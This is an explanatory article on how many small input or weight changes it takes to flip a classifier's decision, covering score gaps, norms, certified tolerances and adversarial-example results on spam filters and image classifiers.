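# How many small changes it takes to flip a classifier's decision, and how to bound its tolerance

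## What it means for small changes to flip a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers compute a score from the input and compare it with a fixed cut-off, called the decision threshold. The score can change gradually, but the decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Whether a few small changes will flip a decision therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how far those changes can move it.

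The question comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations, on spam filters, to 2004. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated the search for a decision-flipping change as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and used this method to get malicious PDF files past detectors. The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently did the same to image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using changes too faint to see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Researchers still use the language of attack, but the same mathematics applies to accidental changes such as typing errors or camera noise.

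### Score, threshold and score gap

A spam filter is a good running example because a reader can work through its calculation by hand. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that gives each word the probability that an email containing it is spam, estimated from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For a new email, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from a neutral 0.5, combines those probabilities into one for the whole message, and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

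Graham's combining rule is simpler in odds than in probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.9 means 9 to 1 and 0.99 means 99 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds of the fifteen words. Taking the natural logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score in log-odds rises by 4.6 for a word at 0.99, falls by 4.6 for a word at 0.01, and doesn't change for a word at 0.5. The threshold of 0.9 is 2.2 on this scale.

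The score gap is the distance from the score to the threshold. An email that scores 4.6 has a gap of 2.4. Many authors call this gap the margin, but some use that word for a distance in the input.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The gap is then the winner's logit minus the runner-up's, and changes in both logits can close it. If the winner's logit is 5.0 and the runner-up's is 3.2, the gap is 1.8, and it closes if the winner's falls by 0.9 and the runner-up's rises by 0.9. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that for any classifier that picks its highest logit, the decision can flip only if the size of the change in the winner's logit plus the size of the largest change among the other logits is at least as big as the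 gap.

### Why the scale matters

Two emails that the filter scores at 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equally far from the threshold in probability, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.099, but their gaps in log-odds are 2.4 and 4.7. If each change a sender can make is worth 0.5 log-odds, the sender needs at least five changes for the first email and at least ten for the second. The difference is even larger between two of Graham's own examples, a spam message that the filter only just caught and a typical one whose fifteen words all scored 0.99.

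| Email | Probability | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds | Fewest changes worth 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's borderline spam | 0.9027 | 0.0027 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Scored 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Graham's typical spam | almost exactly 1 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 134 |

The probability scale squeezes everything above 0.9 into a tenth of a unit, so it hides most of the distance that changes have to cover. Suppose an email has fifteen telling words, all at 0.99, and its sender replaces them one by one with words at 0.01. Each replacement lowers the log-odds by the same 9.2, but the probability is still 0.99 after seven replacements, and the eighth takes it to 0.01. Someone watching only the probability would have concluded after seven edits that editing had no effect.

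Graham remarks that the exact threshold hardly matters, since few emails score in the middle of the range. That is a fair point about which emails the filter blocks, but we can infer little from it about how many edits would get a blocked email through.

Log-odds suit this filter because a given word changes them by the same amount whatever the score. The scale is otherwise arbitrary. If every score and the threshold were multiplied by ten, the gap would grow tenfold, but no decision would change and no email would become harder to disguise, because each word's effect would also grow tenfold. A gap is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the effects that might close it. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that an ordinary neural network may have a much larger gap than one built for stability, yet lose it after a much smaller change to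 the input.

### Measuring the size of a change

The score gap describes the classifier's output, but someone who alters an email or an image changes the input. For them, the natural quantity is the boundary distance, the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it this way for a classifier with two classes and measures size as straight-line length. Measuring size differently can change the answer a great deal.

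A computer stores an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the count of each word. A change is then a list too, showing how much each entry went up or down, and a norm is a rule for turning that list into one size. Four are in common use:

- l0 counts the entries that changed.
- l1 adds up the alterations, ignoring their signs.
- l2 is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations.
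- l-infinity is the largest single alteration.

Adding three occurrences of one word to an email and deleting four of another changes their counts by 3 and −4. This change has an l0 size of 2, an l1 size of 7, an l2 size of 5 and an l-infinity size of 4.

Suppose a filter, unlike Graham's, counts repeated words, and each added occurrence of an innocent word lowers the log-odds by 0.5. An email with a gap of 2.4 needs five additions to flip the decision. The sender can add five different innocent words once each or one innocent word five times, and the log-odds fall by 2.5 either way.

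| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five innocent words, once each | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |
| One innocent word, five times | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the sender can only add whole words of this kind, this email's boundary distance is 1 under l0, 5 under l1, 2.24 under l2 and 1 under l-infinity. The change that achieves this distance also depends on the norm. Of the ways to reach the boundary, repeating a word is the smallest change under l0 and the largest under l-infinity.

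The right norm depends on the purpose. Biggio and colleagues argue that it should reflect the effort the manipulation takes. For spam, they suggest limiting the number of words the sender can alter without losing the message's meaning. They add that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from PDF files, so some changes that are small under a norm are not possible in practice. A model's robustness can also depend on the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to changes spread thinly over the whole input (l2 and l-infinity) can be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few entries (l0 and l1).

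*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out fixed inequalities that link the norms. For an input with d entries, the l2 size of a change is at least its l-infinity size and at most √d times that size, and the l1 size is bounded by the l2 size in the same way. These bounds become loose when d is large. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 entries, and limits the change to each entry to 3/255, where the full range of brightness is 1. Nobody would notice a shift of that size in one pixel. If every entry moves by the full amount, however, the l2 size is about 4.6 and the l1 size about 1,770, so a tolerance is close to meaningless unless its norm is stated.

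### What cannot flip a decision, and what must

Asking how many small changes it takes to flip a decision can mean two things. We may want to know how much change is guaranteed to leave the decision the same, even if someone picks the changes most likely to flip it. Or we may want to know how much change is guaranteed to flip the decision, even if someone picks the changes with the least effect.

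For the email with a gap of 2.4, suppose that every edit available to the sender lowers the log-odds by between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever other edits the sender has made. Four edits lower the log-odds by at most 2.0, so they cannot flip the decision. Ten lower them by at least 2.5, so they must flip it. With five to nine edits, the outcome depends on which edits the sender picks, so more computing power would not narrow this range.

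The number of changes needed can vary widely with the kind of change. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied two filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The best words they could identify by sending test messages took 9 additions on one filter and 29 on the other. Educated guesses, meaning words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, took 149 and 112. Words chosen only for being common in English took between about 845 and 2,110. Random dictionary words did not work at any number, because on average they made a message look more like spam. Spammers had been padding their messages with random words for some time, and the filters had learned to associate those words with spam.

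That last result undermines the second question as posed. No number of changes is guaranteed to flip the decision unless every change moves the score towards the threshold by some minimum amount, because changes can also leave the score where it is or move it away. The useful question is then how small a well-chosen change can be and still flip the decision, and the answer is again the boundary distance.

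Images show the same contrast between chosen and unchosen changes. Szegedy and colleagues found that tailored changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made a network misread every handwritten digit they altered. Random noise averaging 1.0 per pixel, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly legible to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Fawzi and colleagues later proved that for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's d entries, resistance to random noise exceeds resistance to the worst change by a factor proportional to √d, which is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels. A random change spreads its length over all d directions, and only one of those directions moves the score. Testing a classifier with random noise can therefore greatly overstate how far inputs are from its decision boundary.

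Computing the boundary distance exactly is usually infeasible for complex models. Brau and colleagues point out that deciding whether any change up to a given size flips a standard neural network's decision is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Analysts therefore bound the distance from below and above. A tolerance is an amount of change that a decision is said to withstand, and a certificate is a tolerance that someone has proved. The boundary distance is the largest possible certificate, so every certificate is a lower bound on it. An attack is a search for a change that flips the decision, and the size of any such change it finds is an upper bound. If a proof covers every change up to l2 size 0.5 and the best attack succeeds at 0.8, the boundary distance lies between 0.5 and 0.8. A better proof or a better search could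 narrow that interval.

### Stable and correct are different properties

A certificate establishes that a decision will not change, but not that it is right. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

One of the wrong decisions Graham's filter made was over a thousand times farther from flipping than one of its correct ones. The filter let a spam message through because it happened to mention Perl, Python and other terms from Graham's own correspondence. The log-odds of the message's fifteen words add up to about −35, which is more than 37 below the threshold. The borderline spam that the filter correctly blocked was 0.03 above the threshold.

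Fawzi and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless. They also construct a linear classifier that labels every image in a toy task correctly but can be made arbitrarily fragile. The task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter, and the classifier relies on total brightness alone. On four-pixel images with lines about 1 unit brighter than their background, its boundary distance can be as little as 0.1.

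A decision can survive small changes and still be wrong. Kalita and Singh tested how well stability indicates correctness by applying six mild alterations, including small rotations, blur and JPEG compression, and checking whether each classifier kept its answer. In every family of models they tried, the resulting consistency score was worse at identifying errors on clean images than the classifier's own top probability. Among images with similar gaps, the amount by which the logits moved distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Consistency did add information when the classifier's confidence was already corrupted, as with noisy or deliberately attacked images. On a set of retinal scans, however, many wrong answers were stable, even after the researchers retrained the whole network on scans of that kind.

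## Counting the changes when their effects add

The simplest tolerance to prove is a count of changes. If we know the most that any single change can move the score, we can work out at least how many changes it takes to cross the gap between the score and the decision threshold. For some classifiers, we can find the exact number.

### From one change to many

Suppose someone alters an input k times in a row. Write s₀ for the score at the start, s₁ for the score after the first change, and so on up to sₖ. The total movement is the sum of the movements at each step:

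sₖ − s₀ = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The cancellation works for any classifier, however complicated, because it depends only on arithmetic.

Suppose no change can move the score towards the threshold by more than c, the per-change bound. Then k changes can move it at most k × c in that direction, so crossing a gap of m takes at least m/c changes, rounded up to a whole number. With a gap of 3.0 and a bound of 0.9, m/c is 3.33, so a flip takes at least four changes. The bound doesn't need to limit movement away from the threshold.

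The rule requires c to bound the effect of a change whatever other changes came before it, because the second bracket in the sum starts from s₁, not s₀. Measuring each change only at the starting input is therefore not enough.

Graham's spam filter shows why, even though it adds up log-odds. It scores only the fifteen most telling words, so a telling word that the sender adds pushes another word out. An email with fourteen words at 0.98 and the rest neutral has a gap of 52.3. The first innocent word added at 0.01 pushes out a neutral word and lowers the log-odds by 4.6. Each later one pushes out a word at 0.98 and lowers the log-odds by 8.5, so seven additions are enough to close the gap. Dividing the gap by the first word's effect of 4.6 would wrongly give a minimum of twelve.

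A valid bound for this filter has to allow for the worst exchange. The filter keeps every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and adding, deleting or replacing one word exchanges at most one of the fifteen words. Each edit can therefore move the log-odds by at most 9.2, regardless of earlier edits. Dividing 52.3 by 9.2 gives 5.7, so the sender needs at least six edits. This lower bound is proven, though it is one below the true minimum of seven. The earlier figure of twelve was too high to be a valid lower bound. In neural networks, the effect of one change can depend much more strongly on the others, as a later section shows.

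### Sorting the effects

The m/c rule treats every change as if it were as strong as the strongest. When the effects are fixed, we can use each effect's actual size.

The standard case is a linear score, the weighted sum of the input's entries, where the effect of a given change to one entry doesn't depend on the others. Sorting the available effects from largest to smallest and adding them until the total reaches the gap gives the fewest changes that can flip the decision. This count is exact because no k changes can move the score further than the k largest effects combined, and making those k changes moves it that far. Adding the effects from smallest to largest instead gives the number of changes that must flip the decision, whichever ones are chosen.

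In this example, the gap is 3.0 and seven changes are available, with effects of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 towards the threshold. In the last column below, a movement of exactly 3.0 counts as a flip.

| Number of changes | Largest possible movement | Smallest possible movement | Choices that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 of 21 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 of 35 |
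| 4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0 of 35 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5 of 21 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5 of 7 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1 of 1 |

The m/c rule gives a lower bound of four changes, and the sorted sum gives the exact minimum, which is five. A flip is guaranteed only if the sender makes all seven changes, because the six weakest add up to 2.8. The two rules can differ by much more. If one change had an effect of 0.9 and all the others had 0.1, the m/c rule would still give four, but the sender would need 22.

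*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any linear classifier with yes-or-no features, a program can find out whether k changes can flip a decision by trying only the k features that move the score furthest towards the threshold. The paper also shows that the same question is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers.

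They also address how few features must stay fixed so that no change to the others can flip the decision. For a linear classifier, fixing the strongest features is again the best choice. In the example, ruling out the change worth 0.9 is enough, because the other six together reach only 2.8.

For a linear classifier, we can quickly find the fewest changes that flip a decision, but counting exactly how many combinations of changes flip it, as in the last column of the table, is much harder. Seven changes give only 128 combinations to check. In general, though, Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs a linear classifier accepts is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a broad class of counting problems. Fast methods can still approximate the count closely.

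The sorted sum requires only that the score be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and these terms need not be linear. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies it to decision stumps, which are rules that compare one feature with a cut-off and add one of two amounts to the score. A classifier may contain hundreds of stumps, several of which use the same feature. The method groups the stumps by feature and, for each feature, finds the largest fall in the score that changing its value could cause. It then sorts these falls and adds up the k largest. The result is exact even though the score jumps when a feature crosses a cut-off.

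When a rule tests two features in turn, as in a deeper decision tree, the effect of changing one feature can depend on the other. For a collection of such trees, determining whether a given number of changes can flip the decision is NP-complete.

### When changes differ in cost

Counting treats every change as the same size. If the limit is on the total size of the changes instead, sorting can fail. Suppose the gap is 0.9 and the sender's changes can have a total size of at most 10. One change has size 6 and moves the score by 0.7. Two others have size 5 each and move it by 0.5 each. The first change has the largest effect, both overall and per unit of size, but neither of the others fits within the limit alongside it. The other two together fit the limit and move the score by 1.0, which flips the decision.

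This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use it to prove that finding the exact answer for decision stumps is NP-complete under l1, l2 and every other norm between l0 and l-infinity. They therefore round sizes to a grid, which gives a problem that a program can solve quickly. The rounding never overstates the tolerance, so the answer is a certificate.

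The difficulty of each change also matters to people who want a decision about them to change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) describes a method for finding the least difficult set of feature changes that flips a linear classifier's decision, using integer programming, a general technique for optimising over whole-number choices. After finding one set, the method rules out that combination of features and solves the problem again, which produces a list of alternatives. The proposed measure of difficulty depends on where a value lies in the population, so a feature becomes increasingly hard to move as it nears the top of its range.

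### The distance to a linear boundary

The knapsack difficulty arises because each change is all or nothing. If the entries of the input can move by any amount and the score is linear, a simple formula gives the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

Changing the entries by δ₁, δ₂, … changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the weights. The question is how large this sum can get for a change of a given size.

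- Under l-infinity, every entry can move by the full size. The best change moves each one in whichever direction helps, so the score moves by the size times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.
- Under l1, the entries share one total. The best change spends it all on the entry with the largest weight, so the score moves by the size times that weight.
- Under l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to the length of the change times the length of the list of weights. The sum reaches this limit when each entry moves in proportion to its weight.

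In each case, the greatest movement is the size of the change times a norm of the weights called the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm as the largest weighted sum that a change of size 1 can produce. A change reaches the boundary when the movement it produces equals the gap, so the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of the weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove this for every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018).

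Suppose the seven effects from the earlier example are the weights of seven entries that can move freely, and the gap is still 3.0.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Boundary distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.9 (largest weight) | 3.33 | The first entry moves by 3.33 and the others stay put |
| l2 | 1.55 (length) | 1.94 | Each entry moves in proportion to its weight, from 1.13 down to 0.25 |
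| l-infinity | 3.7 (sum) | 0.81 | Every entry moves by 0.81 |

The l1 distance of 3.33 is the value of m/c before rounding up. Both calculations assume that the strongest effect can be used repeatedly. If no entry can move by more than 1, the l1 distance rises to 4.5, because the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary now moves the four strongest entries in full, for a total effect of 2.8, and a fifth by half. If each entry must move by exactly 1 or not at all, five changes are needed, as in the sorted sum.

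Input values often have limits. For example, a pixel can't be brighter than white. These limits can only increase the true distance to the boundary, so the formula still gives a valid certificate. Under l0 there is no dual norm to divide by. If entries can change without limit, changing any single entry with nonzero weight is enough to close any gap.

The l-infinity distance can be very small for inputs with many entries, because the sum of the weights' sizes grows with the number of entries. For a linear classifier on colour images with 150,528 entries and weights of average size 0.01, moving every entry by 0.002 is enough to close a gap of 3.0. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use this construction to explain why changes too faint to see can flip an image classifier's decision. They show that when the weight list points in a random direction, the change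 needed in each entry is very likely to be tiny compared with the length of the input.

We can also use the formula to build the most tolerant linear classifier. If we scale the weights so that the smallest gap on the training examples is 1, the smallest boundary distance is 1 divided by the dual norm of the weights, so the best weights have the smallest dual norm. Each way of measuring the size of a change has its own dual norm, so a classifier that is optimal for l2 changes may not be optimal for l-infinity changes.

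### Several classes

With more than two classes, the winning class has a separate boundary with each rival class. If the logits are linear, the difference between two classes' weights determines how fast the gap between their logits changes, so the distance to their boundary is that gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. The boundary distance is the smallest of these distances.

The smallest change that flips the decision may lead to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the logits are 5.0, 3.2 and 2.6, and we measure changes by l2. The top class leads the runner-up by 1.8 and the third class by 2.4. If the corresponding weight differences have lengths 0.6 and 1.2, dividing each gap by its length gives distances of 3.0 and 2.0, so the smallest change that flips the decision makes the third class win.

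Kalita and Singh give a short proof of a different result, which holds for every classifier that picks its highest logit, linear or not. A decision can flip only if the gap is at most √2 times the l2 norm of the vector of logit changes.

Suppose a rival catches up with the winner. Let a be the amount by which the winner's logit falls and b the amount by which the rival's rises, either of which may be negative. The rival started at least m behind, so a + b is at least m. For any two numbers,

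(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)²

so (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²). The squared length of the whole movement is the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, so a² + b² can't exceed it. Therefore m² is at most twice the squared length, and taking square roots gives the result.

No constant smaller than √2 would work. If the winner's logit falls from 5.0 to 4.1 and the runner-up's rises from 3.2 to 4.1, the movement has a length of 1.27, and √2 times that is exactly the gap of 1.8. Assuming that each of the two logits can move by the full length gives a cruder constant of 2, which would guarantee the decision only against movements shorter than 0.9 instead of 1.27.

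The constant depends on which norm we use to measure the movement. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a version for every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity. Under l1, the constant is 1 because the two logits share one total. It is √2 under l2, and it rises to 2 under l-infinity because each logit can move by the full amount.

The inequality alone is of little use for predicting flips, because anyone who has computed the new logits can already see whether the decision changed. It becomes useful when we know in advance a limit on how far each change can move the logits. If each change moves them a distance of at most c, whatever changes came before it, then k changes move them at most k × c. A flip therefore needs at least m / (√2 × c) changes, rounded up. With a gap m of 1.8 and a c of 0.4, a flip needs at least four changes, whereas the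 cruder constant would give three. Kalita and Singh instead estimate the limit from a sample of images, a method covered in the later section on calibration.

### Changing the weights instead of the input

Changing the classifier can also flip a decision. Engineers routinely round a network's weights or remove some of them to save memory.

The last layer of a typical network is a linear case. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, z, and each logit is a weighted sum of that list. For a fixed input, z is fixed too, so the logits depend linearly on the last layer's weights. The entries of z now determine how much each weight matters, rather than the reverse.

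The smallest weight change that closes a gap of m lowers the winner's logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up's by m/2, changing each of the two classes' weights in proportion to the matching entry of z. Its l2 size, taken over all the weights, is m/(√2‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. For a gap of 1.8 and a z of length 10, that is 0.127. No smaller change works, because a weight change of size r moves the logits by at most r‖z‖, and by the √2 inequality they must move by at least m/√2 to close the gap. The runner-up is always the nearest rival here, because ‖z‖ is the same for every class.

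One way to compress the last layer is to split its weight matrix into a sum of simple components and drop the weakest. Evans and Tanner show that, for a given input, dropping each component changes the gap by a fixed amount that can be calculated in advance. Compression is therefore another case in which effects add, and the decision flips once the total reduction exceeds the original gap. Dropping some components may widen the gap, which can partly cancel the effect of dropping others.

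For the inner layers, Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for changes to one layer at a time. They work backwards from a chosen set of target logits to the output the layer would have to produce, then find the smallest change in the layer's weights that produces it. The backward step requires the later layers to be invertible near the current point, a condition many networks don't satisfy exactly. The formula is also exact only for the chosen target, and other logits that flip the decision could in principle require a smaller change.

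The researchers tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The formula gave a minimum change of 0.421 for the first layer and about 0.105 for each of the last two. They then searched for flips by training one layer at a time, with a penalty on large changes. All seven searches that flipped the decision used a change larger than the formula's minimum, and all eight that failed used a smaller one. In the last layer, the smallest change that flipped the decision was 0.112, compared with a minimum of 0.105.

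There is no such formula when several layers change at once. Allowing more layers to change can only lower the minimum or leave it the same, since the extra layers can be left alone. For this case, Evans and Tanner use the √2 inequality with an estimate of how fast the logits move as the weights change. On one image with a gap of 2.55, this indicated that removing 10% of an image classifier's weights could not flip the decision. The decision held at 16% and flipped at 17%. But the 10% is only an estimate, because they estimated the rate from the network's slope at particular weights, not along the whole path from the old weights to the new ones. A certificate needs a limit that holds after any earlier changes, just as c does.

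### Ties and rounding

If the changes move the score by exactly the gap, it lands on the threshold, and whether the decision flips depends on the classifier. Graham's filter blocks only emails that score above 0.9, so lowering a blocked email's score to exactly 0.9 flips the decision, but raising a legitimate email's score to 0.9 does not. Barceló and colleagues' linear classifiers also assign a score on the threshold to one fixed class. Kalita and Singh count every score that lands on the threshold as a flip.

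Counting ties as flips is the safe convention for a certificate. The decision is then certain to hold only if the largest possible movement is strictly smaller than the gap. With a gap of 3.0 and a bound of 0.5 per change, the guarantee covers five changes, because six could land exactly on the threshold. In the example with seven effects, two of the choices of five changes and one of the choices of six add up to exactly 3.0. The convention changes how many choices flip the decision, but either way a flip first becomes possible at five changes and certain at seven.

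Computers complicate this because they store most numbers only approximately and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in that order under one standard way of rounding, and as 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. For the effects in the example, ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 3.0000000000000004 for 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2, but exactly 3 when the same numbers are added in reverse. A classifier that needs a movement of more than 3 would flip only in the first case.

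An attacker can exploit such errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used the l2 formula to compute an input's distance from a linear classifier's decision boundary, then searched just within that distance for inputs that flipped the decision. No such inputs would exist in exact arithmetic, but they found them more than half the time on randomly generated linear classifiers and up to 23% of the time on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. In those tests, the computed size of the change could itself be slightly too small. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on its true size instead, they still sometimes succeeded, but less often.

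Subtracting a small safety margin from the distance doesn't reliably fix the rounding error. Jin and colleagues found that the error grows with the number of features and operations, and that in some cases they could still find a flip after subtracting 0.1. They instead use interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Using the lower limit of the distance gives a valid certificate. This accounts for rounding when the certificate is computed, but not when the classifier itself runs. *TAO* (2025) points out that proofs in exact arithmetic can certify networks that fail in practice, and that the same network may add its terms in a different order on different systems.

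Rounding is less likely to change a count than a distance, because counts are whole numbers. In the example, the four strongest changes fall 0.2 short of the gap, and the rounding error in their sum is less than a trillionth, so rounding could not realistically change the answer from five to four. Only totals that almost equal the gap need outward rounding or exact fractions.

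## Changes that pull together and changes that cancel

The m/c rule gives the fewest changes that could flip a decision. That minimum is enough only if every change pushes the score towards the threshold. Changes not chosen to flip the decision, such as camera noise or typing errors, push in both directions and largely cancel, so a flip can take hundreds of times as many changes of the same size.

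### A gap of 1 and effects of 0.01

Suppose the gap is 1 and each change moves the score by 0.01, regardless of earlier changes. If all the changes push towards the threshold, n of them move the score by 0.01 × n, so 100 close the gap.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The total movement averages zero, but any particular total is usually some way from zero. To find its typical size, write e₁, e₂, … for the effects and square their sum:

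(e₁ + … + eₙ)² = (e₁² + … + eₙ²) + (the products of all pairs of different effects)

Each squared effect is 0.0001. Each product is equally likely to be 0.0001 or −0.0001, so the products average zero. The squared total therefore averages 0.0001 × n, and the square root of that average, 0.01 × √n, is the standard deviation. A hundred random changes typically move the score by 0.1, and 10,000 typically move it by 1.

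Even then, a flip is less likely than not. The sum of many independent effects closely follows a bell curve, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, so after 10,000 random changes the score is past the threshold about 16% of the time. It touches the threshold at some point along the way about 32% of the time. The second figure is double the first because a score that has touched the threshold is equally likely to end on either side of it. For every sequence of changes that ends beyond the threshold, reversing each change after the first touch gives an equally likely sequence that ends short of it.

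The relevant figure depends on whether the changes happen together or one at a time. Camera noise alters all the pixels at once, so only the combined effect matters. A spammer who resends an email after every edit and stops at the first success needs the classifier's score to reach the threshold only once.

A slight bias makes a large difference. Suppose each change has a 55% chance of moving the score towards the threshold and a 45% chance of moving it away, so the average movement is 0.001 per change. After n changes, the movement from the bias is proportional to n, while the typical random movement is proportional to √n. Both are 0.1 after 100 changes, and the bias is larger from then on. The score first reaches the threshold after 1,000 changes on average, with a standard deviation of about 315.

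| Number of changes | Movement if aligned | Typical movement if random | Random changes end past the threshold | Random changes touch it at some point | Biased changes end past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1% | 0.2% | About half the time |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 16% | 32% | Almost always |
| 40,000 | 400 | 2 | 31% | 62% | Almost always |

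The percentages are estimates that assume the effects are independent. They can be badly wrong if something links the effects, as a change in lighting links the pixels of a photograph. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of effects raises the typical movement after 10,000 changes from 1 to 10. The certificate holds without this assumption, but only for up to 99 changes.

Someone who can see the score can also make random changes add up instead of cancelling, by trying them one at a time, keeping those that move the score towards the threshold and undoing the rest. About half the changes help, so finding the 100 needed takes about 200 tries. SimBA, an attack on image classifiers, works in much this way. According to *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023), it can succeed more than 98.6% of the time while altering as few as 1,665 of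 an image's roughly 150,000 entries.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. When Szegedy and colleagues first discovered adversarial examples in these networks, they had suggested that such images occupy rare pockets of the input space, created by the networks' extreme non-linearity.

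Their argument starts from the precision of the input. Digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should treat two images the same if no entry differs by more than a fraction of a step. But a linear score adds up the differences across all entries. As the l-infinity formula implies, moving each of n entries by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × a × n, where a is the average size of the weights.

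If the signs were random and the weights equal in size, the score would typically move by only ε × a × √n. In the earlier example of a colour image whose entries each move by 0.002, aligned shifts close the gap of 3.0, but random shifts would typically move the score by only about 0.008. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights but not to much stronger patterns that don't.

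To extend the argument to neural networks, they point out that engineers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. If a network is close enough to linear, its slope at the input should be enough to find a damaging change. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the training loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, responds to each entry. It then takes a single step, moving every entry by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

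| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear logits) | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 small photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network of this kind misclassified less than 1% of unaltered digits. These are historical results for networks with no defence. Even in 2014, training a network on altered images as well as clean ones cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9%.

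The error rates support a weaker claim than the one about precision, because an ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, not a fraction of one. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this value by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them. They also show a photograph that a larger network, GoogLeNet, misclassified after a shift equivalent to one step per entry, but that is a single example. The success of a one-step attack shows that the slope at the input is a good enough guide to cause a flip, but the score may still not be linear all the way to the threshold.

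### Why random tests miss what an attack finds

Because the effects of random changes cancel, random noise is a poor way to find a classifier's weaknesses or to remove them through training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. The networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, about the same as networks trained without noise.

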